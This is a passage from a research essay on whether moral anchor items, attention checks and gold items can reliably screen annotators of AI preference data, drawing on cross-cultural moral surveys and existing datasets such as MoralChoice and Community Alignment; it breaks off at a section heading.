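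The match might have been weaker on raw data. Liu and colleagues left out ties from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. The labels in UltraFeedback, another of the six datasets, come from GPT-4, not people.

Even a match rate above 90% allows mismatches in nearly one pair in ten. In each mismatch, either the earlier annotator made a mistake or the model is confidently wrong, and the certainty score does not show which. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts review the model's candidates before anyone uses them as gold items.

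Moral test items need this review even more, because a model trained on earlier labels reflects what annotators agreed on rather than what is morally right. If slave-owning families had supplied those labels, the method could have made returning a runaway slave the correct answer for new annotators.

A model can also have high confidence for reasons unrelated to the moral question. Suppose Response 1 to the apprentice item is fluent and Response 2 is garbled. The model would confidently rate Response 1 higher, and annotators would agree, but neither rating would require considering the apprentice. The dataset's makers can test for this by swapping the two verdicts while keeping each response's style. If the model still rates the fluent response higher, its confidence did not come from the verdict.

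### Why one pass is weak evidence of attention

In 2011 the political scientists Berinsky, Margolis and Sances gave the same people four instructed checks in one survey, each a question that told them what to select. One asked for their favourite colour but told them to select both red and green. The others asked about websites, political interest and current feelings.

*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reports that 69% of people passed the website check, 73% passed the one about political interest, and 81% passed each of the other two. The correlation between any two checks was only 0.41 to 0.47. These figures imply that about 22% of the people who passed the colour check failed the website check, and that more than half of those who failed the website check passed the colour check. The same people would have passed all four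 checks if each check had measured attention perfectly and people had been either attentive throughout or not at all.

Nakamura and Imai propose a way to estimate the share of attentive people without trusting any single check. Suppose everyone is either attentive or inattentive and takes three checks. There are seven unknowns: the share of attentive people and, for each check, the chance that an attentive person passes and the chance that an inattentive person passes. Three pass-or-fail results can combine in eight ways. The frequencies of these eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent, which is just enough to solve for the seven unknowns. The solution requires that attentive people are more likely than inattentive people to pass each check, and that errors on one check are independent of errors on the others.

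They applied the method to an experiment in the same survey. Each of the 376 respondents read one of two articles about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, one emphasising free speech and the other public safety, and then said whether the university should allow the rally. The table shows how much the public-safety article reduced support for allowing it.

| People included | Reduction in support | 95% interval |
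|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35.9 points | 26.7 to 45.1 |
| Those who passed the check just before the article | 41.1 points | 29.6 to 52.5 |
| Those who passed all four checks | 39.7 points | 27.0 to 52.4 |
| Attentive people, as estimated from three checks | 47.9 points | 34.2 to 61.6 |

The effect was slightly smaller among people who passed all four checks than among those who passed one, though the intervals are wide enough for this to be chance. If inattentive people dilute the effect, we would expect it to be larger among those who passed all four. The corrected estimate, 47.9 points, is the largest partly because Nakamura and Imai divide the effect for everyone by the estimated share of attentive people, about 75%, and dividing by a share below 100% always makes the effect larger. They assume that the article had no average effect on inattentive people.

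Strict rules can also exclude people who were paying attention. In another survey that Nakamura and Imai re-analysed, 2,454 people read tips for spotting false news and answered three comprehension questions. About 82% got each question right at the first attempt, but only 65.6% got all three right. The corrected estimate is that 83.6% had taken in the advice. If that is right, a rule requiring three correct answers would have excluded at least a fifth of the people who understood the tips. A preference project that requires a perfect score on its gold items could exclude attentive annotators in the same way.

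The method could also help with moral anchor items, but not if all three checks are anchor items. An annotator who believes in toughening up the young might fail three stories about cruelty to apprentices because of that belief, and another might fail all three because of a poor translation. Because each annotator's errors would not be independent, the method could classify both as inattentive. Combining an anchor item with an instructed check and a pair that contains a mismatched response would be safer, because people are likely to fail these for different reasons.

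### A check that two in five people failed

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about how to regulate AI. Their attention check appeared to ask where people got their news, but the instructions were to ignore that question and select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of eleven sources. Of the respondents, 8,631 (61%) did so, with pass rates ranging from 47.4% in India to 71.5% in South Africa.

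Someone who picked two sources at random would pass one time in 55, so a pass is good evidence that a person read that question. Failing is much weaker evidence that the person ignored the rest of the survey. When choosing between pairs of regulatory proposals, respondents picked those that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who failed the check, the results were "substantively unchanged", with slightly stronger preferences.

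If everyone who failed had chosen proposals at random, an overall gap of 12 points would have required a gap of about 20 points among those who passed. Many of those who failed were therefore probably reading the proposals. Excluding everyone who failed also lowered India's share of the sample from 14.5% to 11.3% and raised South Africa's from 14.2% to 16.8%.

This result is only partly reassuring for preference data. Random answers shrink the average difference between two options but rarely reverse it, so a large survey can tolerate many of them. But in a dataset with one label per item, a careless answer may be the only record of which response is better.

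Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, point out that surveys like these have no objective record of who was inattentive, so the checks cannot be compared with one. Instead, they look for people whose answers do not fit together. In nine survey datasets, this worked best where the survey asked several overlapping questions. A preference dataset that covers unrelated topics, such as recipes and cover letters, has few such overlaps unless its makers add them.

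One of the nine datasets comes from a 2012 survey of 14,765 American high-school students, some of whom deliberately gave extreme or implausible answers. Annotators might do the same with moral questions. Someone who picks Response 2 for the apprentice item as a joke has read the item and may pass every instructed check.

### The missing comparison with factual gold items

All the gold items that Liu and colleagues used were about moral subjects, so their experiment can't show whether moral gold items work better or worse than factual ones, such as the date of a battle. A literature search found no experiment in preference labelling that makes this comparison, though one may exist.

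Some related projects include parts of such an experiment. *PluriHarms* (2026) asked people in the United States to rate the potential harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. It included three checks that told people to give a rating within a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. Participants also completed a moral foundations questionnaire with two "catch" items. In the standard version of that questionnaire, one catch item states that it is better to do good than to do bad. This is close to an anchor item, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would not count it as a fixed point, because it does not condemn or recommend anything in particular.

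*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022) required prospective annotators to answer at least six of seven qualifying questions correctly. Several questions asked which moral foundation, such as care, loyalty or authority, best applied to a rule. The expected answer for "Lying is wrong" was loyalty. Annotators could give that answer even if they saw nothing wrong with lying, and might reasonably choose another category if they condemned it. The expected answer for the rule against sharing medical information without permission was authority, which is much less obvious than the rule itself.

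*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) would be a better source of items. Each of its low-ambiguity scenarios offers two actions, and experienced annotators judged whether one was clearly preferable and which of Gert's moral rules each action broke. They were told to treat effects on animals as equal to effects on people, which sets aside one of the disagreements Gert describes. Researchers could rewrite the clearest scenarios as user questions with two responses.

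A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning annotators to four groups, given moral anchor items, factual gold items, instructed checks or no gold items. A separate panel would first confirm that about 99% of careful readers choose the expected answer to each moral and factual item. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only mean that one set was easier. The items should also match in number, length and layout. Annotators can learn to recognise gold items, so the researchers should write new ones. Language models can answer gold items too, so the researchers would need some evidence that people were doing the work.

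All four groups would then label the same further items:

- factual items with known answers
- moral items with agreed answers, which would not affect anyone's pay
- contested items such as the comedian's joke, some of them shown twice

The trial would have to be much larger than the one in 2025. Suppose the gaps were the same size as those Liu and colleagues found, each annotator labelled seven ordinary items, and half of the annotators failed a gold item. The trial would then need about 600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference between the gaps. If only one annotator in five failed, it would need about 1,100 per group.

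Accuracy on the factual items would show whether moral anchor items detect inattention as well as factual gold items do. If both kinds worked equally well, a manager who cares about attention should prefer factual items, since using them doesn't require defending a moral premise. Moral anchor items would be worth the extra trouble if they better predicted who labels the other moral items correctly.

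The contested items would show whether screening also selects for moral opinions. Suppose 60% of all annotators would let the comedian keep his joke, and the figure is the same among those who passed the factual items but only 50% among those who passed the moral anchor items. The moral items would then be filtering out more people on one side of a legitimate disagreement. The repeated items would help show whether the excluded annotators held steady views or were answering at random.

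The group without gold items would show whether the tests change people's answers. Nakamura and Imai note that checks may prime respondents and alter their later answers. After reading several stories about people tormenting each other for fun, annotators might be quicker to condemn the comedian, even if they all passed the checks.

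## Surveys of which moral claims people nearly everywhere accept

If 99% of a panel condemn the user who locks up the apprentice, we learn only about people like the panel's members. Preference projects may hire annotators in many countries, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim agreement across times and cultures. To test this claim, we have to distinguish societies' norms from their members' views, since a society can have a norm against tormenting people for fun even if a tenth of its members reject it. The broadest evidence is about societies, whereas annotators are individuals.

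### Sixty societies in the ethnographic record

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good. The study used a digital archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. It took 60 societies from a stratified random sample covering six regions. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

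They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, published between 1704 and 2009. Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

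| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Paragraphs calling it bad | Societies with evidence that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

The one negative case out of 962 comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk report that they approved of respect for property.

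This is good evidence against the view that any behaviour might be a virtue somewhere, though the evidence is much stronger for some behaviours than for others. If 54 randomly chosen societies include no counterexample, we can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all societies of that kind are counterexamples. With nine societies, that limit rises to 28%. Most of the blanks are probably due to thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven values.

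Old ethnographies cannot show how many people in a society held a value. An ethnographer who writes that the Bemba respect their elders is reporting a norm, which some of the young men may not have shared. The coding rules were also generous, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Some of the norms may also have protected only insiders, since the codebook's entry on theft covers not stealing "from your group at least".

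None of the seven behaviours is about cruelty. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom offered the intuition that anyone who walked up to a stranger anywhere in the world and punched him in the face would have a lot to answer for. Curry and colleagues replied that, on their theory, how people judge harm depends on the context. They predicted that people will condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and treat some harm to rival groups as morally neutral. They had not yet tested this, but they cited earlier research in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge.

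### How much intentions matter in ten societies

In the anchor item about the apprentice, the user acts "only because his panic makes me laugh". If people in some societies pay little attention to motives, this clause might affect their judgments less than its author expects.

For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive to do it, and in others he did it by accident or had a reason not to. People rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and how it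 would affect his reputation.

Overall, the odds of a judgement one step harsher were five times as high when the act was intentional. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intent made no significant difference overall among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) reports that people in Madagascar expect catastrophe to follow incest even when the couple did not know they were related. They fully understand that the couple did not intend to commit incest, but they are also concerned with what society would be like if such things happened.

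The apprentice item can still work where people care less about motives, because someone who thinks it is wrong to terrify a boy, whatever the reason, will still choose Response 1. An item would not work there if its answer depended entirely on motive, as when the user breaks a neighbour's pot by accident and asks whether he did wrong.

Barrett and colleagues also asked about possible excuses for hitting someone. Self-defence and necessity (hitting a person to get at a bucket and put out a fire) greatly reduced blame almost everywhere, including in Yasawa. Insanity and honest mistakes did so only in some societies. In another story, the man who struck the blow believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy, although his community disagreed. No society treated this belief as an excuse. This is encouraging for the item's makers, because the former apprentice gave almost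 the same argument for choosing Response 2. But the results are averages, and the story stated that the community disapproved, whereas the former apprentice says the older workers in his workshop approved.

### The same order of answers in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts. About 70,000 website visitors said what a bystander should do. In Switch, he can divert the vehicle to a track where it will kill one person. In Loop, he can also divert it, but the one person's body stops it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, he can stop it only by pushing a large man in front of it.

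On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the levels varied a good deal. The levels may not be typical of each country, because the visitors chose to take part and about a third were young, college-educated men. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) cites a similar study of 45 countries with broadly consistent results and concludes that, so far, only the order looks universal.

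In every country, more people endorse the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge, but most individuals do not draw this distinction. Drawing it requires endorsing the sacrifice in Switch and rejecting it in Footbridge. Since 51% on average endorsed it in Footbridge, at most 49% can have done both. The rest gave the same answer to both cases or reversed the order. Because preference data consist of comparisons, dataset makers could ask which act is more acceptable and fix the answer as Switch, but most individuals' answers to the two cases do not follow that order.

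The levels also varied with a non-moral factor. People endorsed sacrifice less in countries where friends are hard to replace. Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing it makes a person look untrustworthy, which does more harm where new friends are hard to find. This might change what people say or what they think. Annotators who worry about their employer's opinion of them are in a similar position.

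### Little direct evidence on cruelty for fun

These studies do not include the question that matters most for anchor items, which is whether it is wrong to torture or humiliate someone purely for amusement. A literature search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no cross-national survey with that question. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau may well be right that nearly everyone would say yes, but there is little direct evidence.

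Designers of large surveys have little reason to include moral questions that everyone answers the same way, because the answers reveal no differences between countries and no change over time. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025) uses 33 moral questions that two international survey programmes have repeated over the years, on topics including divorce, abortion, euthanasia, prostitution and suicide. The World Values Survey has also asked whether violence against other people can be justified, but without specifying the victim or the reason for the violence.

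An older survey, listed in the supplement to the paper by Curry and colleagues, comes a little closer. People in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia judged various antisocial acts, and the survey found a "general consensus" on how much each act should be tolerated and punished.

The closest evidence on extreme cruelty suggests that opposition to it is not nearly universal. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on mass violence and its causes, reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. The survey counted people who gave all three of these answers: if hell did not exist, we should create it to make evil people suffer forever; such people should suffer unbearable pain "forever"; and at least 1% of humanity deserves this. The share was 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.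 Few people would give all three answers by chance.

The respondents were thinking of punishment, not amusement, so this does not refute any of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's fixed points. It does show that the words "extreme suffering" are not enough to produce agreement. If the apprentice item were about an unrepentant murderer and the user said he deserved it, a substantial minority might choose Response 2 after careful thought.

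### Why agreement stops short of 100%

Even if every respondent believed that tormenting an apprentice is wrong, a survey would probably show something like 97% agreement. Some people click the wrong button, overlook the word "not", answer as a joke or choose at random to finish sooner.

Rating errors can easily look like moral disagreement. *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* (Over) describes a study, published on the website Clearer Thinking, in which Americans rated the immorality of 323 scenarios from 0 to 5. In 77% of the scenarios, at least one person gave a 0 and at least one gave a 5. Very little error is needed to produce such a result. If each of 118 raters has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong extreme by mistake, at least one will do so about 70% of the time. The overall spread of the ratings is better evidence of disagreement. Their standard deviation averaged 1.2,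 compared with about 1.46 if people had used every part of the scale equally, so many of the scenarios really did divide people.

Rating scales add another problem because people may compare the same act with different things. According to *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, a rating has meaning only relative to what the rater is comparing the act with, just as a dog can be big for a pet but not for a mammal. A choice between two responses at least gives everyone the same comparison.

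Asking people again can separate dissent from carelessness. Suppose a fraction d of respondents really think Response 2 is the better answer to the apprentice item and always choose it, a fraction c answer at random, and everyone else always chooses Response 1. The share who choose Response 2 the first time is

r₁ = d + c/2

If the researchers ask again later, with the responses in the opposite order, the dissenters repeat their choice but only half of the careless people do. The share who choose Response 2 both times is

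r₂ = d + c/4

It follows that d = 2r₂ − r₁. Suppose 30 people out of 1,000 choose Response 2 the first time. If 16 of them choose it again, the estimate of real dissent is 0.2%. If 28 do, it is 2.6%. The first survey's results are the same in both cases. Researchers need to ask only the 30 people again, which is cheap, but with so few people the estimate has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way.

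A negative estimate is also informative. If only one of the 30 people repeats the choice, most of them probably answer carefully and made one mistake, rather than answering at random.

The method counts anyone who repeats an answer as a dissenter, including a person who misread the item or answered as a joke both times. The researchers should therefore also ask for a reason. A changed answer does not always mean carelessness, either. *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* (2025) followed students who rated acts such as cheating on a test and tax fraud before and after a two-week trip abroad. Contact with other cultures made them less inclined to see such acts as clearly wrong. A retest within a week or two, with no major events in between, would avoid most such changes of opinion.

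### Cruelty that crowds approved of

No survey can reach the people of earlier centuries, and their conduct is the most serious evidence against moral agreement across time. Romans filled arenas to watch gladiators kill each other. In 1757 a large crowd in Paris watched executioners torture Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed the king, and then use horses to pull him apart. English towns staged bear-baiting until Parliament banned it in 1835. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is somewhere "slighted and condemned by the general fashion of whole societies of men". Curry and colleagues conclude that Locke was wrong, but they did not code cruelty, so they have not shown that he was wrong about cruelty.

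Defenders of the fixed points can reply that the spectators did not see the victims as fellow persons. Many gladiators were slaves, convicts or prisoners of war. The essay on fanaticism makes a similar point about modern atrocities, whose perpetrators often regarded their victims as subhuman or irredeemably evil. On this account, a Roman could sincerely agree that it is wrong to kill a fellow person for recreation and still go to the games.

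They can also reply that amusement was not the official purpose. Damiens's torture was a punishment for attacking the king. Gladiatorial combat began as a way to honour the dead, and spectators admired fighters who faced death bravely. Few people defended any of this by saying that fun was reason enough.

Alan Fiske and Tage Rai give the second reply a much wider basis in their book *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argue that most violence is morally motivated. People who commit it usually feel they ought to, because they think it will create, protect or restore a relationship as it should be. For example, a father beats a disobedient son to uphold his authority, a man kills to avenge his brother, and older members of a group hurt a newcomer to make him one of them. Fiske and Rai are describing how the violence looks to the person who commits it, not claiming that it is justified.

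If they are right, violence purely for pleasure is rare and open approval of it is rarer still, which is what Cuneo and Shafer-Landau need. But it is hard to know whether the moral reasons motivated the violence or were offered afterwards as an excuse. People who enjoy watching an execution, for example, have a motive to say it is about justice. Even an excuse is some evidence of a shared norm, though, because people do not usually invent a better motive unless they expect others to object to the real one.

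Defenders of the fixed points could use these two replies to explain away any popular cruelty, by claiming that the victim was seen as subhuman or that the purpose was honourable. They should say in advance what would count as a counterexample. A clear one would be a society whose members regarded the victim as one of themselves, thought he had done nothing to deserve the cruelty, admitted that its only purpose was amusement, and still approved. Researchers could look for one in the archive that Curry and colleagues used. Until someone has searched, the absence of famous examples is only modest evidence that none exist.

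The replies also create a problem for anyone who writes anchor items. They preserve agreement on the sentence "it is wrong to torment a fellow person merely for fun" by letting people disagree about who is a fellow person and what counts as merely for fun, but an annotator has to decide both before labelling an item.

### Writing the victim and the motive into an item

The safest victim for a test item is someone who has done nothing wrong and whom every annotator regards as a full member of the community. The apprentice nearly qualifies, but it would help to add that he has never harmed the user, since many cultures approve of revenge. If the test's writers make him a thief, an enemy soldier or a member of a despised minority, they can no longer assume that nearly everyone agrees.

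People may also agree that harm matters but differ about who is easily harmed. In *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) trace political disagreement partly to liberals' and conservatives' different assumptions about who is vulnerable. The phrase "terrified of the dark" helps because it states the harm outright.

*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025) found that Chinese participants judged the same wrongs differently depending on how the parties were related. An annotator who pictures the user as the apprentice's master may think the user has some right to be harsh. The prompt could say that the two are equals, or that the user isn't responsible for training the apprentice.

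*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) found that people also generally judged a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities considered it acceptable. An item about a workshop in 1750 whose owner encouraged such pranks would therefore be a poor substitute for one about the user's workplace last week.

A word such as "torture" does not specify a motive. *Measuring Support for Torture* criticises surveys that neither define the term nor describe the situation, because many people will think of an interrogation and the lives it might save. The word "only" in the apprentice item excludes other motives better than any strong word for the act would. Even so, an annotator from a trade with a tradition of initiation may assume that the user is too embarrassed to mention the real purpose. Adding a sentence such as "Nobody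 else at work does this, and he has begged me to stop" would make this assumption harder to believe.

These additions make agreement more likely but do not guarantee it, so the makers need to try each item with people from every large group of annotators. If 300 people in a group all choose Response 1, the makers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the group would choose otherwise. A few people will probably choose Response 2, and the makers can ask them again.

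### Animals as a test case

Suppose the victim is a cat instead of the apprentice, and the user burns it with cigarettes because the way it jumps makes him laugh. Most annotators today would probably condemn him just as readily. But the historical record is much worse for animals, and the philosophical support is weaker. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples are about people, and the broader claim that would cover the apprentice applies to "rational agents", which leaves out cats. Gert lists animals among the cases where informed and impartial people disagree about whom morality protects.

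An item can still be usable despite this disagreement if the competing views lead to the same verdict. Immanuel Kant held that we have no duties to animals themselves, but he condemned cruelty to them because it dulls our sympathy for other people. A follower of Kant and an animal-rights activist would both choose the response that tells the user to stop the cruelty, though they would disagree about almost any similar case.

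Bullfighting is one such case. Its opponents see an audience enjoying an animal's pain, and its supporters see courage, skill and tradition. Eating factory-farmed meat is another. Critics say that someone who buys it for its taste causes severe suffering for a mild pleasure. Many annotators who would accept the general claim "it is wrong to make animals suffer merely for pleasure" eat such meat and do not think they are doing wrong. If the makers fixed labels by applying the general claim, they would mark these annotators wrong on a contested question. They can rely on agreement about the particular act in the cat example, if a trial confirms it.

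Animal items can also measure something other than concern for animals. In one scenario from Over's study, a car kills a person's dog, and the person then cooks and eats it. Nobody in the story hurts the dog, but 26% of the 118 people surveyed gave this the highest immorality rating, and 8% gave it the lowest. The median rating was 4.8 out of 5 among the 45 people whose other answers showed a concern with both impurity and social taboos, and 0.9 among the 15 who showed neither concern. An item about a cat's pain should therefore leave out anything disgusting, or annotators may give the expected answer without thinking about the pain.

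## What existing datasets show about clear and contested items

Several research groups have tried to separate moral questions that have a clear answer from those that don't. Their datasets show how often carefully written items work as intended, and how people who pass the usual checks answer the other items.

### Sorting clear cases from unclear ones

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios for testing language models. They kept only scenarios on which people agreed, so the dataset cannot show how common disputed cases are. Researchers still use it as a source of clear cases. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used 400 of its scenarios to compare how models judge acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

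*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, a dataset of 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios. (The paper gives the total as 1,767, but the two sets add up to 1,367.) For the low-ambiguity set, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of Gert's ten moral rules at a time and asked for a situation, an action that follows the rule and a clearly worse action that breaks it. They removed duplicates and incoherent drafts from the resulting 1,142, then kept the scenarios in which a majority of three annotators judged one action clearly preferable.

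All three annotators agreed on about 90% of these judgements. If they decided independently, each dissented about 3.5% of the time. That is a good result, but a majority vote of three is a weak filter for any single item, because a scenario that only 80% of people find clear would still pass nine times in ten.

The question may also have raised agreement. Annotators answered "Is action 1 clearly preferred over action 2?", and GPT-4 had been told to make action 1 the better one. Unless the researchers changed the order, an annotator who always answered yes would have confirmed every intended label.

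Some of the draft items have a clear answer but don't test a moral choice. In one, a surgeon either follows the guidelines during a risky operation or makes a critical mistake. Everyone prefers the first, but nobody chooses to make a mistake, so the answer shows only that people want the operation to go well.

The high-ambiguity set began with 100 scenarios that the researchers wrote by hand, ten for each rule. An older OpenAI model used these as examples to write 2,000 more, and the researchers kept 680 after reading them. Annotators said which rules each action broke but not which action was better, so the researchers alone decided that these scenarios were ambiguous. In one of their examples, a student can either write a final paper alone or pay a friend who has offered to help. This does not seem clearly more ambiguous than dealing yourself better cards from the bottom of the deck, which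 is in the low-ambiguity set.

All three annotators gave the same answer about broken rules 70% of the time in the ambiguous scenarios, compared with 83% in the clear ones. The gap may be partly due to the answer "Unsure", which the instructions for the ambiguous set offered. Still, people seem to agree fairly often about which rules an action breaks, even when the choice between the actions is difficult. This fits Gert's view that people share the rules but rank the harms differently.

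About 100 annotators worked on MoralChoice, 90% of them in the United States and the rest in other English-speaking countries. The labelling cost $4,600, so a similar project could afford many more annotators per item. It would also need annotators from outside English-speaking countries before using the clear scenarios to check an international workforce.

### Confirming that an item is moral

People can agree that one option is better without thinking that the difference is a moral one. Liga and colleagues checked these two judgments separately because they wanted to know whether language models use the same internal mechanisms to judge a theft and a rude remark. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or parts of words), such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed in prudence,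 etiquette, taste or the quality of someone's reasoning, and some did not involve conduct.

Five annotators, who did not know what the study expected, rated 242 pairs. For each pair they answered four questions:

- Which version is better?
- How much worse is the other one?
- Does the difference involve a judgement of anyone's action, choice or work?
- If so, how far is it a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, each on a scale from 0 to 3?

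A moral pair stayed in the set if at least four annotators chose the intended version, at least four saw the difference as moral, and the median moral rating was at least 2. Eighty of the 89 moral pairs passed.

Agreement about which version was better was almost complete. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.977. It is calculated as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

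so it is 1 if people always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. If the better version appeared equally often in each position, chance disagreement would be 50%, and an alpha of 0.977 means that two annotators disagreed on only about 1% of pairs.

Agreement was lower on the kind of standard involved (alpha = 0.738). According to Liga and colleagues, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one in the 15 pairs that failed, nine of which were moral. Almost all the difficulty was therefore in classifying the pairs rather than in choosing the better version.

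Annotators can choose the expected response to an anchor item for a prudential reason, even when the item is meant to test moral judgement. One might think, for example, that the user should release the apprentice because the user could otherwise lose his job. Asking a trial panel what kind of mistake the user is making would reveal this and add little to the cost of a trial.

Language models could help with a first sort, but people would still have to confirm the results. When Liga and colleagues asked 14 fairly small open-weight models what each phrase was a matter of, the models favoured the annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time.

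The phrases describe acts, so a dataset's makers would still have to turn each pair into a prompt with two responses and test those.

### How many people have to agree

Five annotators are enough to find badly written items, but too few to show that nearly everyone would accept an answer. If a share d of a population would reject the expected answer, the probability that n randomly chosen people all accept it is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest d compatible with unanimous agreement at 95% confidence. The table gives this limit for different panel sizes, assuming random sampling, which none of these projects quite achieved.

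| Number of people judging the item | Where a panel of this size occurs | Dissent still possible if all of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | MoralChoice | 63% |
| 5 | Liga and colleagues' phrases | 45% |
| 10 | Some prompts in Community Alignment, a large preference dataset | 26% |
| 100 | PluriHarms, the set of harm ratings | 3% |

Many similar items together give stronger evidence than these limits suggest. If 80 separately written pairs all produce near-unanimous choices, large hidden dissent about most of them is unlikely. But a manager who marks an annotator wrong on one item needs to know how widely people agree on that item, and three or five people are far too few to show that.

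### Known-answer checks in current projects

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) say in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that they trained every participant and used attention tests and human audits of written explanations. They present the tests as a way to confirm the quality of the work, but an attention test does not require a moral answer.

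Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. Auditing these explanations also works on contested questions, where known-answer items can't be used. For example, an annotator who thinks a comedian should drop a joke can show that he read both responses by saying what he disliked about the one defending the joke. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the annotator is right.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also used attention checks that were not moral. The study compared language models' scores with human scores to find out whether the models rate their own answers too highly. Trained annotators rated 5,364 responses for completeness, conciseness, logic, correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The researchers avoided prompts that were potentially harmful or very subjective. For the attention checks, they altered responses in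 simple ways that should lower the score for a particular quality. They removed annotators who repeatedly failed and had others redo the work.

In a separate test, a more expert team rated 210 of the responses. The regular annotators matched the experts' ratings 91% of the time on average, and over 84% of the time on every quality. Even with these checks and no moral question involved, they differed from the experts on about one rating in eleven.

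The study also shows that alpha can be misleading when nearly every item has the same answer. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, yet the average alpha was only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute this to very uneven scores. If almost every response deserves a high score, people will often agree by chance.

Anchor items can have the same problem. If Response 1 is correct on all of them and annotators choose it 99% of the time, with the exceptions scattered at random, two annotators will agree 98% of the time. That is also the rate expected by chance, so alpha will be about 0. A manager who saw only the alpha might throw out excellent items. Swapping the order of the responses on half of them would raise alpha to about 0.96 without changing anyone's judgement.

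Success with checks on attention or completeness does not show that moral anchor items would work, though none of this shows that they would work badly.

### Responses that hide disagreement

Annotators can disagree about values only if the responses express different values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One response might offer comfort through the user's faith, while another might say that healing takes time. People will disagree about which is better, and neither choice is a mistake. But if both responses are secular, annotators will choose on other grounds, and the data won't show this disagreement.

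To see how common such disagreement is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, and chose one of four responses to each. For most prompts, the researchers generated three of the responses with language models and selected them by hand to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension contrasts religion and tradition with reason and social change, and the other economic and physical security with individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions.

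Language models' answers varied much less. When the researchers took four ordinary answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards tradition. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. (Another language model classified the answers, with an accuracy of 80 to 91% on responses that people had already labelled.)

High agreement in a preference dataset may therefore mean only that its responses were alike. This similarity probably also makes natural anchor items rare. Most current models would tell the user to let the apprentice out, so two ordinarily sampled answers would both condemn the user, and the wrongness of tormenting people would not determine which was better. The item's makers have to write Response 2 themselves or instruct a model to write it.

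### The same person, a similar question

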